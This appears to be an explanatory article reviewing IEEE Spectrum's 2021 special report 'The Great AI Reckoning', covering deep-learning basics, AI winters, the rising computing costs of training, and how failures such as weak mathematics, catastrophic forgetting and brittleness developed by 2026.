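# IEEE Spectrum's 2021 special report "The Great AI Reckoning" and how its forecasts fared

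## What did the special report contain, and what did it claim?

"The Great AI Reckoning" is a special report on artificial intelligence (AI) in the October 2021 issue of the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Its articles deal mostly with the limits of deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI successes of the 2010s. They cover what it costs, how it fails, how far it still depends on people, and whether disappointment might bring another "AI winter", a period in which funding for and interest in AI collapse. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the field began to change very fast. The issue therefore records what well-informed engineers and journalists expected just before that change.

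IEEE Spectrum is published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. IEEE describes the magazine, founded in 1964, as its flagship and most widely read title, produced by staff journalists and editors. The magazine reports nearly 400,000 member readers in its media guide. IEEE advertised the October issue to this audience of working engineers by promising a look at what was next for deep learning, a visit to a robot laboratory and "the 7 biggest weaknesses of neural nets".

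### The articles and their authors

Eliza Strickland, an editor at the magazine, wrote the overview, *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. She argued that AI had been through repeated booms and busts and that deep learning might be reaching its limits, but that another bust was not likely. She also produced a two-page explainer, *How Deep Learning Works* (2021), with her colleagues Moore and Schneider.

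The longest list of complaints was in *7 Revealing Ways AIs Fail*, where the science journalist Charles Choi (2021) collected cases of brittleness (failure on inputs that differ slightly, or in an unfamiliar way, from the training data), embedded bias, catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new), decisions that nobody can explain, misplaced confidence, missing common sense and bad mathematics. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) argued in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* that the computing needed for each further gain in accuracy was growing so steeply that researchers would have to change their methods or accept much slower progress.

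Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had spent decades building commercial robots, contributed the essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (Brooks, 2021). He argued that nearly every successful use of AI either has a person somewhere in the loop or is in a setting where a mistake would have very minor consequences. The subtitle adds a forecast that AI would not surpass human intelligence "anytime soon".

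Two more articles covered robots. In *How DeepMind is Reinventing the Robot*, Chivers reported from Google's London AI laboratory on why methods that work for games and images transfer badly to robots. A computer can play thousands of games of Go in minutes, but a robot that needs three seconds to pick up a cup can practise only twenty times a minute. In *How the U.S. Army Is Turning Robots Into Team Players*, Evan Ackerman, who covers robotics for the magazine, described military engineers who distrusted systems whose reasoning they could not inspect and were combining deep learning with other methods.

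Strickland, her co-authors on the explainer and Ackerman wrote as the magazine's journalists. Brooks and the four academics were outsiders arguing a case, and they made the issue's two most quotable claims, about ruinous costs and the person in the loop. Choi and Chivers mostly reported what researchers had told them.

### How a neural network learns

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Moore and colleagues explained it with a network that reads handwritten digits. The network consists of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron in the first layer holds one number, the grey value of one pixel of the image. That number travels along connections to the neurons of the next layer, and each connection multiplies it by a "weight", which can be positive or negative. A neuron in the second layer adds up everything that arrives and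 applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … has the output

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where f is the activation function. Its output goes on to the next layer in the same way. The last layer has one neuron for each of the ten numerals, and the one with the highest value gives the network's answer. "Deep" refers to the hidden layers in between.

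The network's weights start at random values, so its first answers are worthless. During training, the computer adjusts the weights automatically. It feeds in images with known labels and expresses the difference between the actual and desired output as a single number, the loss. In a step called back-propagation, it works backwards from the output layer to find which small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It makes those changes and repeats the procedure with another random set of examples until the loss will not fall much further. Geometrically, the computer is looking for a low point in a landscape with as many dimensions as the network has adjustable parameters.

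Catastrophic forgetting follows from this procedure. An article in UnHerd, a British online magazine, gives the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then trains on buses and cars. The new training changes the same weights, and the network becomes useless at recognizing cats.

Thompson and colleagues gave the example of Noisy Student, then a leading image-recognition system, which had 480 million parameters but only 1.2 million labelled training images. According to classical statistics, such a model should overfit, meaning it should learn random quirks of its training examples along with the general pattern. In practice, starting the parameters at random values and adjusting them step by step largely avoids this.

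They also explained why having so many parameters can be worthwhile. Suppose that 100 details in an X-ray indicate whether a patient has cancer, but nobody knows in advance which 100. One approach is to ask radiologists and oncologists which details matter and give the program only those. The program then learns quickly and with little computing, but it stops improving if the experts have left something out. The other approach is to give the program every detail and train it to pick out the ones that matter, which takes far more data and computing but can be more accurate. AI researchers had been arguing over versions of that choice since the 1950s.

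### Two winters and a thaw

Strickland began her history in the summer of 1956, when mathematicians and computer scientists met for about eight weeks at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, who organised the workshop, had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his proposal for it. Two camps formed around that time. The symbolists, among them Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, wanted to write knowledge down as facts and rules that a program could apply logic to. The connectionists wanted artificial neural networks to extract the knowledge from data. The two camps competed for the same funding and did not like each other much.

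Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell psychologist funded by the US Navy, developed the first neural network, the perceptron. It had 400 light sensors, about 1,000 neurons and a single output. In 1958 the New York Times quoted him saying it would be the first device to think like a human brain. Thompson and colleagues found that he was more careful in his own publications, where he called it a "pattern-recognizing device" and warned, in his first paper on it, that larger networks would soon overburden an ordinary computer.

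Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was less careful, writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Such hopes had led American and British government agencies to fund a good deal of speculative research. When the results fell short of the promises, the agencies cut funding, and the first AI winter followed in the 1970s.

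Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which encoded the rules of one discipline, such as law or medicine. The most ambitious symbolic project of the period was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a machine common sense. By 2017 his team had entered 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, but Strickland judged Cyc still nowhere near general intelligence.

IEEE Spectrum shared the enthusiasm. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, John Horgan recalled that in 1984, when he worked at Spectrum, the magazine produced a special issue on how AI would transform the world. He edited an article for it by the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth, who expected machines to soon take over the work of doctors, lawyers, financial experts and other professionals. The article was most likely part of *The machine as partner of the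 new professional* (1984), a set of eleven short pieces by Hayes-Roth, Wallich and colleagues in the June issue. Its subtitle included the warning that expert systems "may soon usurp human roles". The issue seems to have been less focused on AI than Horgan remembered, since the set also covers office routine, engineering careers and factory automation, and Rubinstein (1984), in *Beyond 1984*, introduced the issue under the theme of technology and the individual.

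The second winter arrived in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems crashed because the specialised hardware they needed could not compete with cheap desktop computers. By the 1990s neither rule-based systems nor neural networks were fashionable among academics. In 1998 Horgan tracked down Hayes-Roth to ask how the predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed, told Horgan he had "a mean streak", and conceded that AI had not lived up to expectations and that a program that does one specialised thing, such as playing chess, does not easily adapt to another.

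The cheap computers that ruined expert systems let the connectionists run networks with many layers, but the connectionists still lacked data. Over the following two decades, the web supplied it in the form of photographs, text and video. The video-game industry supplied the other thing they needed, the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip for rendering images that also suits the arithmetic of neural networks.

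Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, combined these in 2012. He entered a network, AlexNet, in the annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Strickland reported that AlexNet had an error rate of 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. A year later almost every entrant used neural networks. By 2017 many entrants had reached an error rate of 5 percent, and the organisers ended the contest.

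Her figures are top-5 error rates, although she did not label them that way. By this measure, a program erred only if the right label was missing from its five best guesses. Top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, was much higher, close to 40 percent for AlexNet. Elsewhere in the issue, Thompson and colleagues treated 5 percent error on ImageNet as a distant and ruinously expensive goal, but they meant top-1 error, so the two articles do not contradict each other.

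According to a history in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the boom that followed quickly outgrew that of the 1980s, as Google, Facebook and Microsoft put billions of dollars into acquisitions and research teams.

### How pessimistic was the magazine?

The special report claimed less than the word "reckoning" suggests. Strickland wrote that another AI winter was possible "in the not-so-distant future", then added that this might instead be the moment when engineers brought about an endless summer. By the end, she confidently forecast that another winter was not coming. She wrote that funding was at a record, that companies were adopting AI because it immediately improved their profits and would "never go back", and that she saw "scant evidence that there's a fizzle in our future".

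She doubted the technology more than the business. Deep-learning systems, she wrote, served narrow purposes and could not transfer an ability from one task to another. For example, an army robot that cleared roads could not make coffee. Toddlers, by contrast, watch the world, form a mental model of it, act, and correct the model, all from very little data. She called this kind of learning "well beyond the capabilities of even the most advanced AI today". She was describing the systems of 2021 and gave no date by which these limits would or would not fall. She also left open whether researchers would make deep learning more flexible or need approaches nobody had yet thought of. The candidates she mentioned included neuro-symbolic systems, which use neural networks for perception and rules for reasoning, and meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn.

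In her one real warning about the future, she reported many researchers' worry that the computation used to train the largest systems could not keep growing at its current rate, and referred readers to Thompson and colleagues for the argument. An OpenAI analysis had found that this computation doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that.

The magazine also printed large-type quotations from well-known researchers throughout the issue. Two appear within the article on costs, though neither is about computing costs and neither is dated on the page. In one, Andrew Ng, who founded the company Landing AI, says that good results on a test set are not enough to put a system into use. In the other, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University argues for a humanistic AI that would attract a more diverse range of people to the field. The quotations came from interviews given between 2015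 and 2021, so they are not a poll of expert opinion in the autumn of 2021.

The mood outside the magazine was similar. Vanian (2021) interviewed Michael Littman of Brown University, co-author of a large survey of the field, for *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter*, a Fortune newsletter published that September. Littman recalled that in 2016 hype had been at least as high as ever and some experts had feared a collapse. He thought the field had since "dodged our first threat of an A.I. winter". Executives kept spending on AI even though self-driving cars and robot pizza cooks had disappointed.

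### Language models before ChatGPT

Strickland's overview does not mention GPT-3, the most famous large language model of the time, which OpenAI had presented in 2020. Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they would soon transform AI. The overview's examples of success are self-driving cars, voice assistants, translation, and victories at Go and the video game StarCraft II. It cites OpenAI only for its analysis of computing and for a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube. Choi's evidence on common sense and mathematics does include language models, as systems that failed the tests.

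Thompson and colleagues mentioned the "much-lauded" GPT-3 when discussing expense, and said it cost more than $4 million to train. OpenAI's researchers noticed a mistake in their implementation but didn't fix it, because retraining the model would have cost too much. The argument did not address GPT-3's language abilities.

The magazine was not unusual in missing this. Vanian singled out transformers, the type of neural network on which GPT-3 is built, as the important recent advance in handling language. But he added that such systems could not reason, and the use he suggested for them was helping call-centre workers identify customers' problems.

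## Did rising computing costs stall deep learning or bring an AI winter?

Training costs rose steeply after 2021, as *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* had warned, but deep learning did not stall and no AI winter had come by December 2026. The article's mathematics helps explain the rise in costs. Its main error was underestimating what the extra spending would achieve.

### Why accuracy costs so much computing

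Improving a model k-fold means reducing its typical error to 1/k of what it was. Such an error generally falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so the improvement takes at least k² times as many examples. Thompson and colleagues also accounted for the extra computing needed when a model has more parameters than examples, as Noisy Student did. If the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to n, and the computing needed for training is proportional to parameters times examples, the computing grows as n², or k⁴. A tenfold improvement therefore takes at least 10,000 times the computing.

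The article condensed a longer research paper, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), which used a simulation to measure how much more data and computing flexible models need. Only 10 of 1,000 possible variables mattered. A model given only those 10 reached a certain accuracy with 15 observations, while a model that had to estimate all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, here a penalty that pushes the model to ignore useless variables, cut this to 175 but reduced the computing needed far less than the data.

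The fourth power is a lower limit, and in practice computing grew faster than that. The team went through 1,058 papers and plotted the ImageNet error of published models against the computing they used, on logarithmic axes. The fitted line had a slope of −0.11, so ten times the computing cut the error by only about 22 percent. This means computing grew as roughly the ninth power of performance (1/0.11 ≈ 9), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. For other tasks, the exponents ranged from 7.7 for question answering to around 50.

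| Improvement | Theory (k⁴) | ImageNet, as published in 2021 (k⁹) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the error | 16 times the computing | 512 times |
| Cutting it from 5 to 1 percent | 625 times | about 2 million times |

One of the article's examples fits the steeper curve. By 2018 the network NASNet-A had half the error of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, but used more than 1,000 times as much computing. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold gain. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which costs money.

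The evidence for the ninth power was much thinner than "more than 1,000 papers" suggests, because few papers disclosed how much computing they had used. When Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues revised *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in July 2022, they had 1,527 papers, but their main ImageNet estimate was based on 80 models. That estimate was also steeper, at about the twelfth power.

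A critic had raised a more basic objection within a week of the first version. That version drew its curve through systems that differed in many ways besides size, and it cited none of the controlled experiments in which researchers had trained one design at many sizes and measured how the error fell. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published such a study of language models earlier in 2020.

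The revision added a section in reply, arguing that experimenters often measure what happens when they shrink a good design. If the small versions do badly, the curve looks steep and promising, although it may show only that the design works poorly when it is small. The NASNet models alone had an exponent of 5.3. Extending their curve to the size of one of the largest vision models predicted an error of 6.85 percent, more than two points better than the record, but no NASNet model had come close to that error rate. This is a fair answer for image recognition. It doesn't settle the matter for language models, because the revision considered only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, which excluded the generative models on which companies were about to spend the most.

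### The forecast of 5 percent error by 2025

ImageNet records had improved steadily, and if the trend continued, error would fall to 5 percent by 2025. Thompson and colleagues calculated that training a system that accurate would take 10¹⁹ billion (10²⁸) floating-point operations, cost $100 billion and produce as much carbon as New York City does in a month. The article never named its error measure, but the revised paper confirms that it was top-1 error, since it lists CoCa, the best system of 2022, with a top-1 score of 91 percent and an error of 9 percent.

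They did not expect anyone to pay that price. Researchers would either find more efficient methods or give up on such problems, in which case "progress will languish". The article gave some evidence that costs were already changing decisions. DeepMind's researchers chose not to try several designs for one component of their StarCraft II system because training was so expensive. A large European supermarket chain dropped a deep-learning system that had markedly improved its sales predictions, because its executives thought it would cost too much to train and run.

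The article apparently paired its ninth-power curve with a $100 billion cost estimate based on a higher exponent. In 2020 the lowest error rate was about 11.5 percent, according to Synced (2020), an AI news site. On a ninth-power curve, reducing that to 5 percent takes (11.5/5)⁹, or about 1,800, times as much computing. The 2020 paper estimated 100,000 times as much, even in its more optimistic model. That factor matches an exponent of about 14, which the team had obtained from a cruder measure of computing (the number of processors times their speed times the running time).

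The 2022 revision lowered the estimate a hundredfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP and about $1 billion. But it also reported that an exponential curve fitted the data roughly as well, and on that curve the same 5 percent would cost $100 trillion. Because two plausible curves give such different costs, the dollar figures are more useful as a warning than as an estimate.

The error rate kept falling, though more slowly than the trend. *OmniVec* (2023) reported 7.6 percent, down from the previous record of 8.9 percent. Srivastava and Sharma (2025) reported what appears to be the lowest published figure, 6.4 percent, in *OmniVec2*. They trained a single network on about 12 kinds of data, including images, video, audio and text, and credited its accuracy to knowledge shared across tasks. The forecast of 5 percent by 2025 therefore missed by 1.4 percentage points.

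By then the target had lost much of its meaning. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation images with trained annotators and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A system that always named a correct object would have an error rate of about 12 percent on the old labels, so one with an error rate of 6.4 percent must be reproducing many of the mistakes, presumably because it learned similar ones from the training images.

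Wrong labels also distort which images count as hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) picked out images that many classifiers got wrong, then tested 36 other models on them. Mislabelled images accounted for 49 percent of those models' errors. Further progress towards a 5 percent error rate would therefore have partly reflected how well a network could guess the labellers' habits.

### What a training run was worth

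In *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?*, a November 2021 AIhub discussion of the article, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University agreed that brute force was running into diminishing returns, but he expected better theory to make it unnecessary. He "would be amazed" if researchers were still spending this kind of money in ten years. He also called the article misleading about special-purpose chips, saying it had claimed that nobody used them. In fact, the article counted Google's chips among those in use and said that analog, optical and quantum hardware had yet to have much impact.

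Dietterich's ten years run until 2031, but so far spending has risen. GPT-3 had cost more than $4 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model Grok 4, at a cost of roughly half a billion dollars. That amount of computing is a twentieth of the article's forecast and about five times the revised figure for 5 percent error. The costs of reaching the revised targets were described in the revision as prohibitive, but xAI paid for computing on that scale, though for a purpose other than classifying photographs.

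Cheaper computing helped. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations by the article's figures and about 10¹⁸ by Epoch AI's, so the price per operation had fallen roughly tenfold. Training still used a lot of energy, about 300 gigawatt-hours of electricity for Grok 4 by Epoch AI's estimate. At half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that would emit 150,000 tonnes, well short of the article's comparison with New York City, which emits about 4 million tonnes in a month. Thompson and colleagues also pointed out that most of the money spent on a widely used model goes on running it rather than training it.

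In the article's calculation, a training run lowers the error on one task. Few people would pay $100 billion, or even $1 billion, to make a computer better at telling dog breeds apart. The supermarket chain would have had to justify the whole expense of training through better sales predictions alone. Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University made a related complaint in the AIhub discussion, that people were using deep learning for everything and each application needed its own enormous amount of computing.

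A large language model changes this calculation, because one training run produces a system that can translate, write software, summarise documents and answer questions. The ninth-power relationship may still hold for each task, but the developer can spread the cost of training over all of them and over all its customers. If a run costs $500 million and 50 million people pay for the result, training costs $10 per customer.

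Thompson and colleagues did consider this possibility, which they called meta-learning. Instead of building separate systems for dogs, cats and cars, researchers might train one system on all of them and use it many times. They judged this promise "far from being realized", and in 2021 they had evidence for that view. Andrei Barbu of MIT and his co-authors had shown that image-recognition systems lost nearly half their accuracy when objects appeared in unfamiliar poses. Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, and others had found drops of more than 10 percent even on new images chosen to resemble the old ones. Thompson and colleagues concluded that a general system might need enormous amounts of data. Developers of language models had that much data in the text of the web, and they could train on it without labels.

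### Efficiency that came from scale

Researchers did change their methods, as Thompson and colleagues had urged. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026. Better methods therefore reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year, on top of any gain from cheaper chips.

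*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this is the solution the article had hoped for, in which cleverness replaces spending. Neil Thompson co-wrote the paper and supervised the project. An earlier study he co-wrote had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The new team tried to identify the inventions responsible.

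They began with a small transformer and replaced its modern components one at a time, measuring how much more computing the network then needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than half the computing. The changes they tested included the move to transformers from the older LSTM networks (long short-term memory, a design that reads text in sequence). Together, all the changes made training only 7.9 times more efficient at that size, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

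Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains when they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers produced a 352-fold gain. A second change was in how to divide a budget between a larger network and more data. Kaplan's study had favoured larger networks, but DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow equally. This correction added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach's team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

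The team extrapolated a long way from its largest transformer, which had 29 million parameters, and a somewhat different curve for the LSTMs would change the factors considerably. The two changes still made up most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the curves by 25 percent in either direction. If the result is right, the article was partly wrong to present more efficient methods and ever more computing as alternatives, because the best methods mainly helped developers who were already spending heavily on computing, and their advantages were hard to notice at small scale. Meanwhile, the computing used for notable models had been growing 4.1-fold a year.

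### Was there another winter?

In the AIhub discussion, Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University called the article "highly misleading" and said it was far too early to predict AI winters, although the article had predicted slower progress and did not mention a winter. Hanson said he had felt a reckoning coming in the 1980s, because neural networks were failing on hard problems, but "I don't see it here".

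Funding has supported his view so far. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI at about $93.5 billion in 2021, then a record. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies alone were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Private investment and corporate bonds are not directly comparable, and the companies do not borrow only for AI, but funding has clearly not collapsed.

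Some still warned of a winter. Rodney Brooks, who wrote the special report's essay on people in the loop, said in January 2024 that there "may be yet another AI winter" just around the corner, and told readers to prepare for it. Hiltzik discussed the warning alongside Brooks's other predictions in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, a Los Angeles Times column. In 2018 Brooks had expected the next big thing after deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he accepted large language models as that thing. He thought the enthusiasm for them was following a cycle that AI had been through many times in sixty years. Nearly three years later the winter had not arrived, but the warning is hard to refute because Brooks said only that a winter "may" be near and gave no date.

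The danger that the Bank of England described in November 2026 comes from too much money. According to Reuters, the Bank found AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which could let trouble spread more easily. It thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls, and said they depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expected. In the 1970s funders withdrew because the research had disappointed them, but lenders could now withdraw even if the models kept improving, if profits came too slowly to pay for the data centres. Progress would then probably suffer, because Cunningham and colleagues list capital and electric power among the things that may limit the growth of computing, and past gains in efficiency have depended on that growth.

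## Which of the seven failures of AI persist?

By December 2026, AI had clearly overcome only one of the seven failures on Choi's list, bad mathematics, which more data and computing had seemed least likely to fix. Developers had found good ways around catastrophic forgetting, and a few models had learned to indicate when they lacked an answer. Brittleness, missing common sense, bias and unexplained decisions had changed more than they had lessened.

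### Mathematics

Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, told Choi that the latest models were "still just not as reliable as a pocket calculator". His group had trained a model on hundreds of thousands of math problems with worked solutions. The model then scored about 5 percent on 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent.

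*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. The medallist had an hour to solve a random sample of only 20 test problems and got 18 right, missing the other two through arithmetic errors. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. The models scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent.

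Making the models bigger hardly helped. The best score, 6.9 percent, came from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training on mathematical exercises. GPT-3, more than 100 times larger but without that training, got 5.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that at the then-current rate of improvement a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent, and they concluded that progress would probably require new algorithms. Extrapolating from GPT-2's results gives the same figure. Its accuracy rose from 5.4 to 6.9 percent as the model grew fifteenfold, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases.

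They had also tried the idea that later worked. When their models wrote out a solution step by step before answering, accuracy went down.

Accuracy on MATH rose with larger models. Early in 2022, researchers at Google found that large language models did much better on word problems when the examples in the prompt showed the intermediate steps. That June, Google presented Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter model further trained on scientific and mathematical text. It solved about half of the MATH problems by generating many step-by-step solutions to each and choosing the most common answer. Minerva had thus passed 40 percent with about 5 × 10¹¹ parameters.

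Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, took this further. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a variant called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the model writes many solutions to a problem whose answer is known, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. The model can therefore improve without copying human-written solutions. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the approach widely known.

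Models then improved quickly on harder tests. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, similar to scores on MATH in 2021. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

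AI has also solved open problems in mathematics. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof of exactly how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. Also in November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that solved the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

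Hendrycks had suggested to Choi that neural networks might struggle with mathematics because they process information in a highly parallel way, whereas mathematics usually takes a long series of steps. People cannot do huge calculations in their heads either, he noted. He was probably right. A network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing an output. If it writes down its reasoning, as people do with pencil and paper, each new word becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the number of sequential operations can grow with the length of the text.

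The failed experiment of 2021 shows that giving models room for more steps was not enough, because they also had to write steps good enough to build on. The call for new algorithms was partly right, since reinforcement learning on a model's own solutions was a change of method. But Minerva had already passed 40 percent using a familiar type of network with better data and prompting.

### Catastrophic forgetting

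Shahroz Tariq and his colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea ran a website where people could check whether an image was a deepfake, a realistic fake made by AI. They trained a network to spot one kind. New kinds appeared within months, and when they trained the network on those, it quickly forgot how to detect the old ones, Tariq told Choi. Raia Hadsell of DeepMind told Chivers about an agent that won every game of Pong 20 to 0 but, after some training on Breakout or Pac-Man, would lose every game of Pong by the same score.

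One remedy is to keep a separate network for each task, but then the number of networks grows with the number of tasks, and nothing learned on one task helps with another. Tariq's group instead mixed a little of the old training data in with the new, which he compared to reviewing a summary of a textbook chapter before an exam.

Hadsell preferred elastic weight consolidation, which she had helped to develop and which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) explained in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*. After the network has learned task A, the method estimates how important each weight is to that task. While the network learns task B, the computer then minimises

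L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, measured roughly by how sharply the network's outputs on task A change when that weight moves. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for more important weights. Weights that matter little to task A can still change freely.

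Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on an agent that learned Atari games one after another. The agent learned several games with the penalty, but without it forgot each game so quickly that on average it barely learned one. The drawback, as noted in the UnHerd article, is that each new skill constrains more of the network and leaves less of it free to learn.

Developers of large language models mostly avoid catastrophic forgetting. They mix all kinds of text together during training, so the model doesn't train on one subject for so long that it loses what it learned about others. They then usually freeze the weights. Asawa (2026) explained in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* that a released model can still use new information from its context (the text it receives with a request) or from notes stored outside the model.

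Forgetting returns when someone trains the model further. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models with 1 to 7 billion parameters lost knowledge, reasoning ability and reading comprehension during further training, with greater losses in the larger models. Other work found that learning new tasks also weakened safety training. Part of the damage was superficial. The models still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it properly, and freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this.

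Tariq's method of mixing in old data has held up well. A small amount of old data let a 10-billion-parameter model absorb new text with almost no loss. Reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting than ordinary training on supplied examples, apparently because it tends to find the solution that changes the model's existing behaviour least. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives.

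It is harder to build a system that gets better at a job by doing it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of improvement with sequences of related tasks in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer, so its score should rise as it learns the layout. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so the agent has to discard part of what it has learned.

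To separate learning from ability, they ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before every question. The normalised gain is

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context, gained only about 25 percent, but it beat more elaborate systems built to manage memories. Better storage would not have fixed every failure. In a sequence on patient studies, one agent with a notepad dismissed relevant information because it wrongly attributed that information to a different study.

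These results are dated, since the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* includes none of the leading models of late 2026. Newer models seem to use notes better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that access to stored notes improved Claude Fable 5's results in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, but this was only one game, and Anthropic was testing its own model. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he has cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Neural networks still forget when they are trained carelessly, and the usual workarounds do not amount to learning during use.

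### Brittleness and common sense

Choi's best-known figure is that image-recognition systems misidentified a school bus lying on its side 97 percent of the time, but it comes from a test of 30 objects, mostly vehicles. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) made computer renderings of these objects at random angles and positions, some of them far from the camera. Google's Inception-v3 network recognised 83 percent of the ordinary views but, for the median object, only 3 percent of the random ones. Mind Matters (2021) garbled the figure further, telling its readers that "97% of AIs" could not identify the overturned bus.

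The weakness was still real. Turning an object by about ten degrees could cause an error. More than 99 percent of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other networks trained on ImageNet, but only 75.5 percent fooled an object detector trained on a different collection. The networks' shared training photographs were therefore probably part of the cause. Adding strange poses to the training data did not help much with new objects of the same class.

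Choi also listed cases of deliberate tampering, such as stickers that made a network misread a stop sign and a single changed pixel that made a network label a horse as a frog. Hendrycks suggested training on as many such examples as possible, but expected rare events to cause failures anyway.

Language models have a similar weakness with words. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, about how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, they added that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Every model tested did substantially worse with the added details. Models have since improved so much at mathematics that the drop may now be smaller, but the underlying complaint has persisted through several generations of models. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said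 in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

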